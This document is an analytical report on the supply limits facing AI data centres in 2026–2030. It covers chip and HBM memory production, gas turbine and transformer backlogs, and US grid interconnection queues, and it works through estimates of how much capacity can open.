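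Some of the wafers counted as AI are used for conventional processors (CPUs). AI agents spend much of their time running ordinary programs, which need CPUs, and Wei says that demand for CPUs is rising in AI data centres. Most of them are made on the same advanced production lines as AI processors. Patel says that TSMC prefers to give capacity to CPUs because it expects steadier demand for them.

### Using older lines and older designs

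TSMC is converting 5 nm machines in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips, and it moves some steps between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. It also plans to close two old fabs and use the space for advanced production. SemiAnalysis expects these changes to push 3 nm production above the lines' nominal capacity in late 2026. Conversion is quick because the building and many of the machines are already there. But Nvidia's previous generation of AI chips, Blackwell, is made with the 5 nm family of processes, so converting those lines replaces some AI chips with better ones rather than increasing the total.

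A more radical option is to design new AI chips for 7 nm, a process that can do without EUV. Patel's interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argued for this. In the same 16-bit format, Nvidia's first Blackwell chips are only about three times faster than its A100, which was made at 7 nm. Part of that gain came from better design, which engineers could repeat on the older process. He guessed that the world might have about as much 7 nm capacity as 3 nm. If each 7 nm wafer provided even half as much compute as a 3 nm wafer, the older production lines would be a large reserve.

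Dylan Patel replied that raw speed understates the difference. Large models run on many chips, and DeepSeek has served its model from groups of 160. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and only about 0.1 terabytes a second between racks. Smaller or weaker chips have to send more of their data over the slow connections. He says that when two Chinese models generate text at 100 tokens a second, Blackwell performs about 20 times better than the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, although Blackwell's raw speed is only two or three times higher.

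That example partly supports the other side. Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process, so the 20-fold gain came from design and networking. Patel accepts that engineers could bring some, but not all, of those improvements to a new 7 nm chip. Huawei already gets more from older processes by putting two chips in one package. He thinks the industry might turn to 7 nm if compute became valuable enough, though doing so would raise costs and use much more electricity.

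This option would loosen the limit on processors but not on memory. A 7 nm AI chip also needs HBM, and if it does less work with each gigabyte, it needs more gigabytes for the same work.

Musk wants to address the shortage by building his own factory, Terafab, that would produce a million wafers a month, about six times TSMC's 3 nm capacity. Patel thinks Musk could get a cleanroom built in a year or two. Developing a competitive manufacturing process would take much longer, since it depends on experience that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel have. Terafab is therefore unlikely to change the supply of advanced chips before the end of the decade.

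### Why memory ran short

HBM is fast because thousands of very short wires connect each stack to the processor. One stack of HBM4, the version that Rubin uses, has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory that took up the same length of the processor's edge would deliver 0.06 to 0.13 terabytes a second, about 20 to 40 times less.

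HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data, and SemiAnalysis expects the ratio to approach four with HBM4. The vertical connections and extra circuits take up space on each chip that could otherwise hold data. Stacking also wastes good chips, because one faulty layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer in a 12-layer stack has a 2 percent chance of failing during assembly, only 0.98^12, or about 78 percent, of the stacks will work.

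Each gigabyte of HBM displaces about three gigabytes of ordinary memory. A processor with 300 GB of HBM uses wafer area that could have produced about 900 GB of ordinary memory, enough for 75 iPhones with 12 GB each. By Patel's figures, the 30 to 33 GW of Rubin chips that TSMC's 3 nm lines might supply in 2027 would need 425,000 to 470,000 memory wafers a month.

Phones and computers use more than half of the world's memory, so makers have plenty to divert to AI. Patel says that memory for phones has tripled in price to about $12 a gigabyte, which adds about $100 to the cost of an iPhone. Cheap phones are affected more because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. His firm expects smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. If each of the 300 million phones not sold in 2026 would have used 6 GB, that frees 1.8 billion GB,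 which is equivalent to 600 million GB of HBM, or enough for two million large AI processors. Makers cannot convert all of it, since they also need equipment to stack and test HBM, but the quantity is large enough to matter. It is smaller than the fall in phone sales suggests because most of the lost sales are of cheap phones with little memory.

If AI chips used ordinary memory instead of high-bandwidth memory, makers would get three or four times as many gigabytes from each memory wafer. But the processors would then spend most of their time idle, which would waste the scarcer 3 nm wafers. Slower chips might suit agents that work unattended for hours, but Patel sees little demand for them. He says Anthropic could probably cut its prices to a quarter or a fifth by running its models at half speed, but hasn't done so because customers don't want slow models. Customers might accept slower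 models if prices rise far enough.

The memory shortage began with a slump in 2023, when memory makers lost money. According to Patel, they built no new fabs for three or four years. Models that reason at length need much more memory, because they have to store information about all the text they have processed and generated so far. SemiAnalysis pointed this out in 2024, but prices took about a year to respond, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. A memory fab takes about two years to build, so Patel expects no significant new ones until late 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile, Micron has bought a fab from a Taiwanese maker of older chips, and the other memory makers are increasing output at their existing sites.

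Other companies' figures also point to a memory shortage, though they don't confirm Patel's exact numbers. Wei told investors that he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86 percent, when TSMC's was 68 percent. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of ASML's July call, reports that ASML expected its sales of machines for memory to grow by more than 75 percent in 2026, compared with more than 25 percent for advanced processors. Memory makers are unlikely to buy so many machines without space to install them, so they may be finding space faster than Patel expected in March, or replacing older machines in their existing fabs.

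Memory makers hope to build memory cells in many layers on a single chip, a design known as 3D DRAM that would store far more data per EUV pass. Patel expects it around 2030, after a major refitting of the fabs. Memory accounts for up to 45 percent of the EUV passes in his estimate for a gigawatt, so 3D DRAM would raise the EUV ceiling considerably.

### Why suppliers built too little

The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. It spent $101 billion in the three years to 2025. Nvidia, one of its customers, was by then making a profit of about $40 billion a quarter. ASML (2025) was also cautious, promising in October 2025 only that its 2026 sales would not be lower than in 2025. A year later its quarterly sales were 56 percent higher.

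This caution was reasonable for the suppliers. A fab costs tens of billions of dollars, and its owner has to pay for it whether or not orders arrive. If TSMC builds too little, it loses some sales, but its customers need years to move to a rival. In January 2026 Wei admitted he was very nervous about an AI bubble and said that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC.

He also had reason to discount what customers told him. In July he said he believed that every customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If three AI companies each honestly expect to win half of a market and order chips to match, their orders add up to 150 percent of what the market needs. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and checks progress on the data centres, so that its chips don't end up in a warehouse.

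Patel argues that such discounts build up along the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic know how much they want, Nvidia plans for a little less, and each supplier further back plans for less again. If four companies in a row each trim the forecast by 10 percent, the last one builds about 66 percent of the original forecast. The companies at the far end, such as Zeiss, also take a long time to expand, so they are the slowest to correct a mistake.

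The suppliers have changed their minds. TSMC raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, nearly twice its yearly average over the previous three years, and expects to spend much more in the next three. TSMC is spending some of that money on machines for nearly finished buildings, which will produce chips in 2027 and 2028. Most of the spending on new buildings will produce nothing before 2029. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but told investors he was not sure whether it would dip before then. If it does, TSMC can delay the new Arizona fabs, whose schedule it has deliberately left open.

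## Gas turbines and transformers

Gas turbine makers are as wary of overbuilding as TSMC, and with more reason, because demand for turbines has collapsed twice since 2000. In July 2026, the American manufacturer GE Vernova was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Large transformers arrive sooner but are harder to do without, because nearly every source of power needs them. A data centre can avoid needing its own gas turbine by running on grid or solar power.

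### Why turbine output grows slowly

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through rows of blades that turn a shaft. In the largest machines, the gas is hotter than the melting point of the blades. The blades survive because cooling air flows through channels inside them, a ceramic coating shields them, and each one is a single crystal of nickel alloy. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and under heat and strain it tends to crack along the boundaries between them. To make a single-crystal blade, a foundry pours the alloy into a ceramic mould and draws the mould slowly out of the furnace, so that one crystal grows through the whole blade.

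Penn State traces the long waits to the small number of foundries that can make these blades, alloys and coatings. BloombergNEF, a research firm, also finds that the limits now come before final assembly, and is concerned about large forgings, generators and controls as well. Makers of aeroderivatives, the smaller turbines based on jet engines, compete with the aerospace and defence industries for the same parts.

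GE Vernova is re-equipping its plants instead of building new ones. By mid-2026 it had installed about 325 new machines in its turbine factories and expected to have about 400 by the end of the year, according to Turbomachinery International's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). This saves the time a new factory would take, but the company still needs more blades and forgings from its suppliers.

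BloombergNEF expects manufacturing capacity for the largest gas turbines to grow 59 percent by 2030, and capacity for the two smaller types to grow about 40 percent. The largest would then make up 72 percent of the total. Of every 100 GW of capacity in 2030, the industry therefore already has about 65 GW (72 ÷ 1.59 + 28 ÷ 1.4), so the planned growth is roughly half of current capacity, spread over several years.

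### Working through GE Vernova's order book

A buyer who is not ready to order can pay for a slot reservation, which holds a place in the production schedule while the buyer arranges permits, fuel and finance. Once the buyer places a firm order, the maker obtains the castings and forgings, assembles the turbine and ships it, and contractors install it. In a simple-cycle plant, the turbine drives a generator and the exhaust heat escapes. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam for a second turbine. It needs less fuel to generate the same amount of electricity but takes longer to build.

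Epoch AI's estimate of three to four years for a large combined-cycle plant is too optimistic for a new customer in 2026, because the turbine alone can take that long to arrive, before installation begins.

GE Vernova had 116 GW under contract in July 2026, of which 53 GW was firm orders and 63 GW was reservations. News reports often call the whole amount its backlog. The company expected to reach an output of 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises evenly between those dates, it will be about 22 GW in 2027 and 27 GW in 2029. The table adds up the company's planned output from July 2026 onwards and compares it with two alternatives.

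| GW made | Second half of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total to end of 2028 | Total to end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output stays at 20 GW a year | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| GE Vernova's plan | 10 | 22 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 56 | 113 |
| 30 GW two years early | 10 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 65 | 125 |

GE Vernova plans to make 113 GW of turbines by the end of 2030, almost exactly the amount it had under contract. This fits its statement that it was already selling turbines for 2031.

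If the expansion failed completely, GE Vernova's total output would be 6 GW lower by the end of 2028 and 23 GW lower by the end of 2030. A forecaster can therefore treat the output of the next two years as nearly fixed, but the 2030 total depends on decisions the company can still change. Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, said "the jury's out" on the plan to reach 30 GW.

By the end of September, GE Vernova (2026) had 122 GW of gas turbines under contract, and it expected at least 130 GW by the end of the year. It plans to produce 103 GW from January 2027 through 2030. The other 27 GW would take up 90% of production in 2031 if output stayed at 30 GW that year.

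### The other two large makers

The German company Siemens Energy had firm orders for about 60 GW of gas turbines at the end of March 2026. In the next three months it booked 15 GW and shipped 6 GW, which left 69 GW, according to Mark Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026). S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reports that the company expected orders and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September.

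| Maker | Firm orders, mid-2026 | Output | When a new order might arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW | 20 GW a year, rising to 30 GW in 2030 | 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15–16 GW in fiscal 2026 | after about three years |
| Mitsubishi | 32–35 GW | plans to double its 2024 capacity | after up to five years |

Mitsubishi's backlog is shown as a range because Jaffe gives two figures. The five-year wait comes from Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He told S&P Global that delivery times across the industry had stretched to five years (*Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026).

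Siemens Energy's three-year lead time seems short given its 69 GW backlog, which would take more than four years to build at 16 GW a year. The company may expect to produce more, or some customers may have booked late dates and left earlier slots open. Its head of investor relations, Tobias Hang, said in June that it had no free slots until fiscal 2028 and that those for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. Even with a three-year lead time, a large turbine ordered from Siemens Energy at the end of 2026 would arrive around the end of 2029.

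Buyers may be able to avoid the queue for gas turbines by ordering from smaller manufacturers. Sonal Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that the shortage is drawing in more suppliers, including Ansaldo Energia, an Italian company that has returned to the American market. BloombergNEF expects Doosan Enerbility of South Korea to more than double its capacity by 2030. A forecaster who counted only the three largest makers would miss this added capacity, though Ansaldo plans to expand its assembly lines by only 28 percent.

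### Few reservations have lapsed

If many buyers gave up their reservations, GE Vernova's 116 GW would overstate how much of its future output it had sold. Its totals give an estimate of how often that happens. It began the second quarter of 2026 with 100 GW, signed 20 GW and shipped 3 GW, which would have left 117 GW if no buyer had withdrawn. It reported 116 GW, and rounding alone could explain the difference.

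The result is similar over a longer period. GE Vernova had 83 GW under contract at the end of 2025 and signed another 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026, according to ServerNews' Russian report *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Of that 135 GW, 122 GW remained at the end of September, so 13 GW left the order book. The company shipped 3 GW in the second quarter and perhaps 5 GW in the third, when its factories were due to reach the 20 GW rate. The other 5 GW or so includes both first-quarter shipments and every reservation that lapsed in the nine months.

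Reservations are also turning into orders. GE Vernova converted 10 GW in the second quarter, and at that rate it would take about a year and a half to convert the 63 GW of reservations it had in July. Siemens Energy aims to convert its reservations within 6 to 12 months on average.

The low lapse rate comes from a rising market, so it doesn't show what buyers would do if demand fell. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025, so a buyer who gives up a slot would pay more for a later one.

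The totals also cannot show whether buyers are selling their slots to one another, because a slot that changes hands stays in the order book. Buyers do have an incentive to sell. Hang said customers were paying extra for early delivery and that speed was "currently more critical than efficiency".

### How many turbines go to data centres?

AI companies began reserving turbines early. In October 2025, hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) held about a third of GE Vernova's paid reservations, according to Particle News' *GE Vernova Beats on Revenue, Reaffirms Outlook as Orders Jump*. Reservations then made up about half of the 62 GW under contract, so the hyperscalers' share would be roughly 10 GW. GE Vernova had already sold most of its slots up to 2028, which suggests that these reservations were largely for 2028 or later.

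By July 2026, data centre companies made up about 20 percent of GE Vernova's hundred or so turbine customers, though their share of the gigawatts could be higher or lower. *The Gigawatt Era* (Bigica, 2026) reports that data centres account for roughly 25 percent of Siemens Energy's order book. A figure of 60 percent also circulates, but it seems to come from an ambiguous sentence in Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy's gas turbine boom brives highest-ever order backlog of €136bn*. The sentence probably means that 60 percent of Siemens Energy's orders in 2025 came from the United States.

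If data centres account for a fifth of GE Vernova's 122 GW and a quarter of Siemens Energy's 69 GW, their share is about 42 GW, most of it for delivery over the next five years, or roughly 8 GW a year. SemiAnalysis expects more than 50 GW of new data centres in 2027 alone. Even if only half of that opens, the two companies' direct sales would supply about a third of the power. The rest would have to come from existing power plants, smaller generators and other sources, so the shortage of large turbines cannot by itself limit how much data centre capacity opens in 2027.

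Direct sales leave out the turbines that utilities buy to supply data centres through the grid. Siemens Energy's market forecast suggests a larger share. The company expects the world to add 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year, of which 70 to 80 GW would be its "base market" without the AI boom. The difference is 30 to 50 GW a year, or about a third of the total. However, the forecast is for demand, and Hang described the market as limited by supply.

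Data centres could also take turbines from other customers, who still hold most of the orders. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said that so much capacity had gone to data centres and the United States that many other customers had put off their decisions. If data centres raised their share of GE Vernova's planned 2028 output from a fifth to two-fifths, they would gain nearly 5 GW that year without any increase in production.

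### Smaller machines, engines and fuel cells

BNP Paribas estimates that GE Vernova charges about $790 per kilowatt for its heavy-duty turbines and $1,800 for its smaller aeroderivatives. One gigawatt of aeroderivatives therefore costs about $1 billion more. A complete one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, so choosing aeroderivatives, which are available sooner, adds only about 2 percent to the total cost, before the extra fuel.

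Aeroderivatives are sold in smaller quantities, though. GE Vernova sold 61 in the second quarter of 2026. At 30 to 50 MW each, typical of its models, they total 2 to 3 GW, compared with 20 GW of new orders and reservations of all kinds. BloombergNEF expects capacity for aeroderivatives to grow more slowly than for the largest turbines, partly because of competition for parts. If most data centre builders switched to aeroderivatives, the usual wait of 18 to 24 months would probably lengthen.

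*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) compares turbines with two other on-site generators, piston engines and fuel cells. Neither needs single-crystal blades, so the blade foundries do not limit their supply. Factories already build piston engines in series for ships, mines and backup power. Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, can arrive fastest. Bloom Energy, the main American supplier, said in 2025 that it had delivered a system to an Oracle data centre in 55 days. But it planned capacity of only 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, a tenth of GE Vernova's turbine output.

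### How the last turbine boom ended

American orders for heavy-duty turbines reached 51 GW in 2025, after averaging less than 10 GW a year over the previous two decades. According to S&P Global, orders were last that high during the merchant power boom of the early 2000s.

Merchant power companies built plants without a guaranteed customer and sold the electricity at the market price. In the late 1990s, after the United States opened its wholesale markets to competition, these companies ordered turbines in bulk, sometimes before they had sites for them. The country added 58 GW of generating capacity in 2002, nearly all of it gas-fired, according to the US Energy Information Administration, but the boom was already over. Enron, a leading energy trader, had gone bankrupt in December 2001, and lenders pulled back from the whole industry. So many new plants had opened that electricity prices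 fell, while gas became more expensive. Developers cancelled orders and tried to sell turbines they no longer needed. NRG Energy and Mirant, two large merchant companies, went bankrupt in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005.

Turbine makers had expanded to meet demand that then disappeared. Demand fell again in the 2010s as wind and solar power became cheaper, and in December 2017 GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business. According to Turbomachinery International, the industry had too much capacity for much of the past decade. As late as 2022 and 2023, gas turbines were "dead", according to an industry source in POWER Magazine's *Gas Power's Boom Sparks a Turbine Supply Crunch*.

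This history helps explain why manufacturers have not rushed to build new factories despite a 50 percent rise in prices. They would still be paying for the factories if demand fell, and Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment* says power developers share this risk. Mitsubishi's finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, told investors that doubling capacity did not mean the company would immediately try to book twice as many orders. In July, GE Vernova was not ready to say when it would sign contracts for 2032. Sutton thought this might be a sign that the company's growth in gas was near its peak.

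A second bust would not necessarily hold back AI. If utilities or speculative developers cancelled their orders, the factories would remain and data centres could take over the production slots, so the waiting time could fall by years within months. If AI companies themselves caused the bust by cutting their spending, turbines would no longer limit compute.

### Large transformers and small ones

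A transformer consists mainly of a steel core and at least two copper or aluminium windings. Power plants need transformers to raise the voltage for long-distance lines, and data centres need them to lower it in stages.

A large power transformer connects a site to the high-voltage grid. It can weigh hundreds of tons, and the maker usually designs it for one location. The core consists of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals keep energy losses low as the magnetic field reverses. In the United States, only Cleveland-Cliffs makes this steel. Skilled workers build up the windings and their paper insulation over several weeks. The factory then dries the whole assembly, seals it in a tank of oil and tests it at voltages well above its normal operating level. If it fails, workers have to take it apart, and a factory has only a few test bays.

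Distribution transformers are much smaller and more standardized than large power transformers, so factories can produce them in series. A one-gigawatt data centre might need about ten large power transformers and several hundred distribution transformers. Late delivery of a distribution transformer holds up only part of the site, while late delivery of a large power transformer can leave one or more whole buildings without power.

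The average wait for a large power transformer has risen but is still well short of five years. The US Department of Energy found that in 2010 these transformers took 5 to 12 months from American factories and 6 to 16 months from foreign ones. According to the research firm Wood Mackenzie, the average US wait was about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. Its survey for the second quarter of 2025 found waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up type that power plants use. News reports commonly give higher figures for both periods, with waits of 24 to 30 months before 2020 and up to five years now.

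| Period | Wait in months |
|---|---|
| 2010, Department of Energy | 5–16 |
| 2021, Wood Mackenzie average | 12 |
| 2024, Wood Mackenzie average | 28 |
| Mid-2025, power transformers | 29 |
| Mid-2025, step-up transformers | 33 |
| Longest reported cases | up to 60 |

The average for 2025 is within the range that news reports give for the years before 2020, so the two series must measure different things. Some buyers may count from their first enquiry and others from the signed order. In Wood Mackenzie's figures, most of the increase came between 2021 and 2024, and the wait grew by only a few weeks after that. A forecaster should therefore use about two and a half years for a typical large transformer, and five years only for unusually large or specialized ones.

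The National Renewable Energy Laboratory reported waits of up to two years for distribution transformers in 2024, four times as long as before 2022. The shortage of distribution transformers has since become less severe than that of large transformers. Wood Mackenzie expected American supply in 2025 to fall 10 percent short of demand for distribution transformers and 30 percent short for power transformers.

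### Can transformer makers catch up?

Transformer makers have started to expand. GE Vernova has bought full ownership of the transformer maker Prolec GE, which was spending about $300 million on its American and Mexican plants. According to StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of an October 2025 investor call, managers said that this spending would peak in 2026 and support sales in 2028, and that they saw no obvious shortage of capacity at Prolec. Siemens Energy is investing €220 million in its transformer factory in Nuremberg. If Prolec's two-year gap between spending and sales is typical, much of the new supply should arrive around 2028, before most of the extra turbines.

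Parts shortages could slow transformer production. Every high-voltage transformer needs bushings, insulated terminals that carry the current through the wall of the tank. In October 2026, GE Vernova agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, which makes bushings and already supplies GE Vernova. Trench has about $5 billion of orders and long-term supply agreements, some reaching into the 2030s, and has doubled its yearly revenue since April 2024. Higher prices may explain part of that growth, but it strongly suggests that Trench can expand production.

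AI companies can easily afford to outbid other buyers. GE Vernova earns about $300 million from electrical equipment for each gigawatt of data centre it serves, or 0.6 percent of the site's total cost, so doubling the price would hardly affect a builder's decision. The company's electrical equipment orders from data centres passed $5 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with the $600 million that Utility Dive reports for all of 2024. At $300 million per gigawatt, $5 billion would equip about 17 GW.

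Data centres compete for large transformers with utilities, which need them to replace old ones and to connect new power plants. A data centre that takes a utility's place in the queue may therefore delay the power supply it is waiting for. Builders can also use refurbished transformers, or several smaller ones in place of a large one. Solid-state transformers, which use electronic switches and need much less core steel, will not help much before the end of the decade. In the autumn of 2026, GE Vernova reported a hyperscaler's order for a 6 MW unit.

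## Grid connection queues and data centre completion dates

A developer with chips, generators and transformers on order may still need permission to connect a data centre to the grid. Grid operators list everyone who has applied. In August 2026, the Texas list held an estimated 474 GW of requests from large users (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is about six times Epoch AI's highest estimate of what all American AI data centres will need by 2030, and developers will build only a small part of what they have requested. Lists of sites under construction are much shorter and more useful for forecasting capacity, though they also have gaps.

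### Two separate queues

Power plants and large users of electricity wait in separate queues to connect to the grid. The developer of a power plant sends a request to the grid operator, which runs a series of impact studies. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) explains that these studies establish what new equipment the grid would need and assign its cost. A developer who accepts the cost signs an interconnection agreement, and construction of the plant and the grid upgrades usually follows.

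Many developers leave the connection queue before the studies are finished. The grid operator PJM began studying a batch of 306 projects in January 2024. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) reports that 216 reached the second phase and 130 the third. The impact studies took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days in the three phases, or 15 months altogether. PJM also had to carry out detailed studies of the equipment.

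A data centre usually applies to its local utility, which studies whether the nearby lines and substations can carry the extra load. The remaining steps are similar to those for a power plant, but the United States has no standard procedure for them. Unlike a power plant that sells to the grid, a data centre can open before its connection is ready, by running on its own generators or agreeing to cut its use at peak hours. The queue for large users therefore doesn't set an upper limit on compute.

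### Five years for a power plant

Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, publishes the standard figures on power plants every year. The table gives the main figures from the July 2026 edition, as the American Public Power Association reports them. The waiting times cover only the regions with data.

| US power plants and storage | Figure |
|---|---|
| Capacity in the queues | 2,061 GW |
| Median time from request to agreement | well over 3 years |
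| Median time from request to operation | over 5 years |
| Capacity requested in 2000–2020 and working by the end of 2025 | 13% |
| Capacity requested in 2000–2020 and withdrawn | 75% |
| Withdrawals after signing an agreement | over 40% |

The median wait has since fallen from 5.5 years in 2025 to 4.8 years for projects that started operating in the first half of 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). At that speed, a plant that applies at the end of 2026 would open in the autumn of 2031. Most plants that will join the grid before 2030 must already be in the queue, apart from those that get special treatment.

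Counting the capacity in connection queues gives only a loose upper limit on how much will be built. The queues held 253 GW of gas plants, the type most useful to a data centre that runs day and night. Only 18 percent of that capacity, about 46 GW, had a draft or signed agreement. If 40 percent of that 46 GW drops out, as in the past, about 27 GW will be built.

The 13 percent figure is also a poor guide to the projects now waiting. It covers requests made under older rules and with a different mix of technologies, which matters because gas projects finish much more often than solar, wind or batteries. The figure varies by region too, and the Texas Tribune cites a Berkeley Lab figure of 22 percent for projects in Texas, the highest of any American grid.

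Recent reforms are changing the completion rate too. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 40 months for those that withdrew in 2024. If weak projects leave sooner, a larger share of those that remain should succeed. PJM also told developers with old requests to apply again and removed those who didn't, which cut 353 projects and 43 GW from its queue in one month. Some of those developers had probably given up long before, so the drop is weak evidence of how many plants will open.

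### Why developers ask for more than they need

A developer who doesn't know which utility can provide power first has good reason to apply to several. Latitude Media reports that developers often announce many projects in parallel and see which can get permits and power fastest. Analysts call the extra requests "phantom" load.

Suppose three developers compete to build a 1 GW data centre for the same tenant, and each applies for a grid connection at four sites. The queues then show 12 GW of demand. When the tenant chooses one site, the other 11 GW drop out of the queues, although every developer was serious about winning. TSMC has the same difficulty judging real demand from its customers' chip orders, but a request to a utility has usually cost much less than an order for chips.

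Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that large users had requested 226 GW of connections from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. By June 2026, ERCOT had more than 438 GW of requests, nearly 89 percent of them from data centres.

Far less has reached the grid. LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* draws these figures from an ERCOT report of March 2026:

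| Large users in Texas | GW | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | about 410 | 100% |
| Approved to start drawing power | 9.0 | 2.2% |
| Operating | 3.9 | 0.9% |

Most of the requests behind the 0.9 percent were too recent for anyone to have built the sites, so it is not a completion rate. Berkeley Lab's 13 percent covers requests that were at least five years old. The difference between the last two rows is more useful, because it shows that about 5 GW of large users had approval in March but were not yet drawing power. They could start without another decision from ERCOT.

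Connection requests also distort official demand forecasts. ERCOT's recent forecasts imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production within six years, but ERCOT says they are wrong because of the influx of data centres, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). In Illinois, the utility ComEd told PJM to expect 11 GW of extra demand by 2040, up from 5 GW in its submission a year earlier.

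Asking applicants for money and technical details removes many of these requests. Oncor, a Texas utility, had a pipeline of nearly 300 GW, but only about 44 GW met the financial and technical conditions for ERCOT's new process, according to Utility Dive. Even 44 GW is probably too high a forecast for the next few years, because it is nearly as much as SemiAnalysis expects all data centre builders to add in 2027.

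### New rules in 2026

In 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, issued the main reform for power plants, Order 2023. The order pushed grid operators to study projects in groups and introduced deposits, readiness tests and penalties for withdrawing. S&P Global (2026) reports that California's queue has since halved, from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026. Batteries account for more than half of the reduction.

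In June 2026, FERC approved a faster track at PJM for a limited number of power plants that can add a lot of capacity quickly, according to the Troutman Energy Report.

Rules for large users are at an earlier stage. On June 18, FERC told PJM either to justify having no application and study procedures for these users or to explain how it would fix the problem. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) suggests that the rules should cover new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. It also asks PJM to offer a service for customers that can limit their grid use, and to avoid disrupting existing agreements. Other grid operators received similar orders. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) notes that the orders do not impose uniform national terms, so waits may continue to vary by region.

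PJM had already been working on its own plan. Its independent market monitor wanted data centres to wait in a queue until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. According to RTO Insider, PJM's board chose instead to let them bring their own new power supply or accept cuts when the grid ran short. On October 9, FERC rejected most of that plan. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that the commission thought the cuts intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory.

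PJM tried again on November 16 with a proposal to study power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC still has to rule on it. If it works, the studies will take much less time, but utilities will still have to build any upgrades required.

Texas regulates its own grid, and until 2026 its transmission companies studied each large user separately. On June 18, the state's utility commission approved "Batch Zero", a single study that will divide the available transmission capacity among users who have shown they are serious. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) says the study should also produce a workable plan for new transmission. Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process* describes a version in which ERCOT would assign each project an amount of capacity for every year from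 2028 to 2032. Developers would then have to sign agreements, put up financial security and prove that they control the land.

Governor Greg Abbott then ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that the first 300 or so projects cannot move forward until mid-December. ERCOT aims to file its audit report on December 10. The April 9, 2027 deadline for the study's results still stands, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). But ERCOT told regulators it didn't yet know how the delay would affect the study (Utility Dive, 2026).

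Policy can therefore change queue times more easily than manufacturing times. A governor can add months to a queue with one letter, and a commission can remove years from it, but no regulator can shorten the weeks it takes to wind a large transformer. For 2027, a forecaster can reasonably assume that Batch Zero will add almost no capacity in Texas, though sites with earlier approvals or their own generators can keep growing, as OpenAI's Abilene site did between May and November.

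### How much could open in 2026?

Construction progress is firmer evidence of upcoming capacity than grid connection requests. Sightline Climate identified 140 data centres worldwide due in 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 16 GW. Early that year, builders had started work on only 5 GW of it. In 2025, 26 percent of 110 projects were late, and Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent to be late in 2026 because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition.

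*Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that builds typically take 12 to 18 months. At that pace, a site started on February 1, 2026 would open between February and August 2027. None of the 11 GW without visible construction could then open in 2026, so at most the 5 GW already under way could open that year.

Sightline's expected delays imply a higher total. The table compares the possibilities, assuming that late projects are of average size.

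| Assumption | GW opening in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only sites under construction, with 26% of them late | 3.7 |
| Only sites under construction | 5 |
| Half of all planned capacity is late | 8 |
| 30% of all planned capacity is late | 11 |
| Everything opens on time | 16 |

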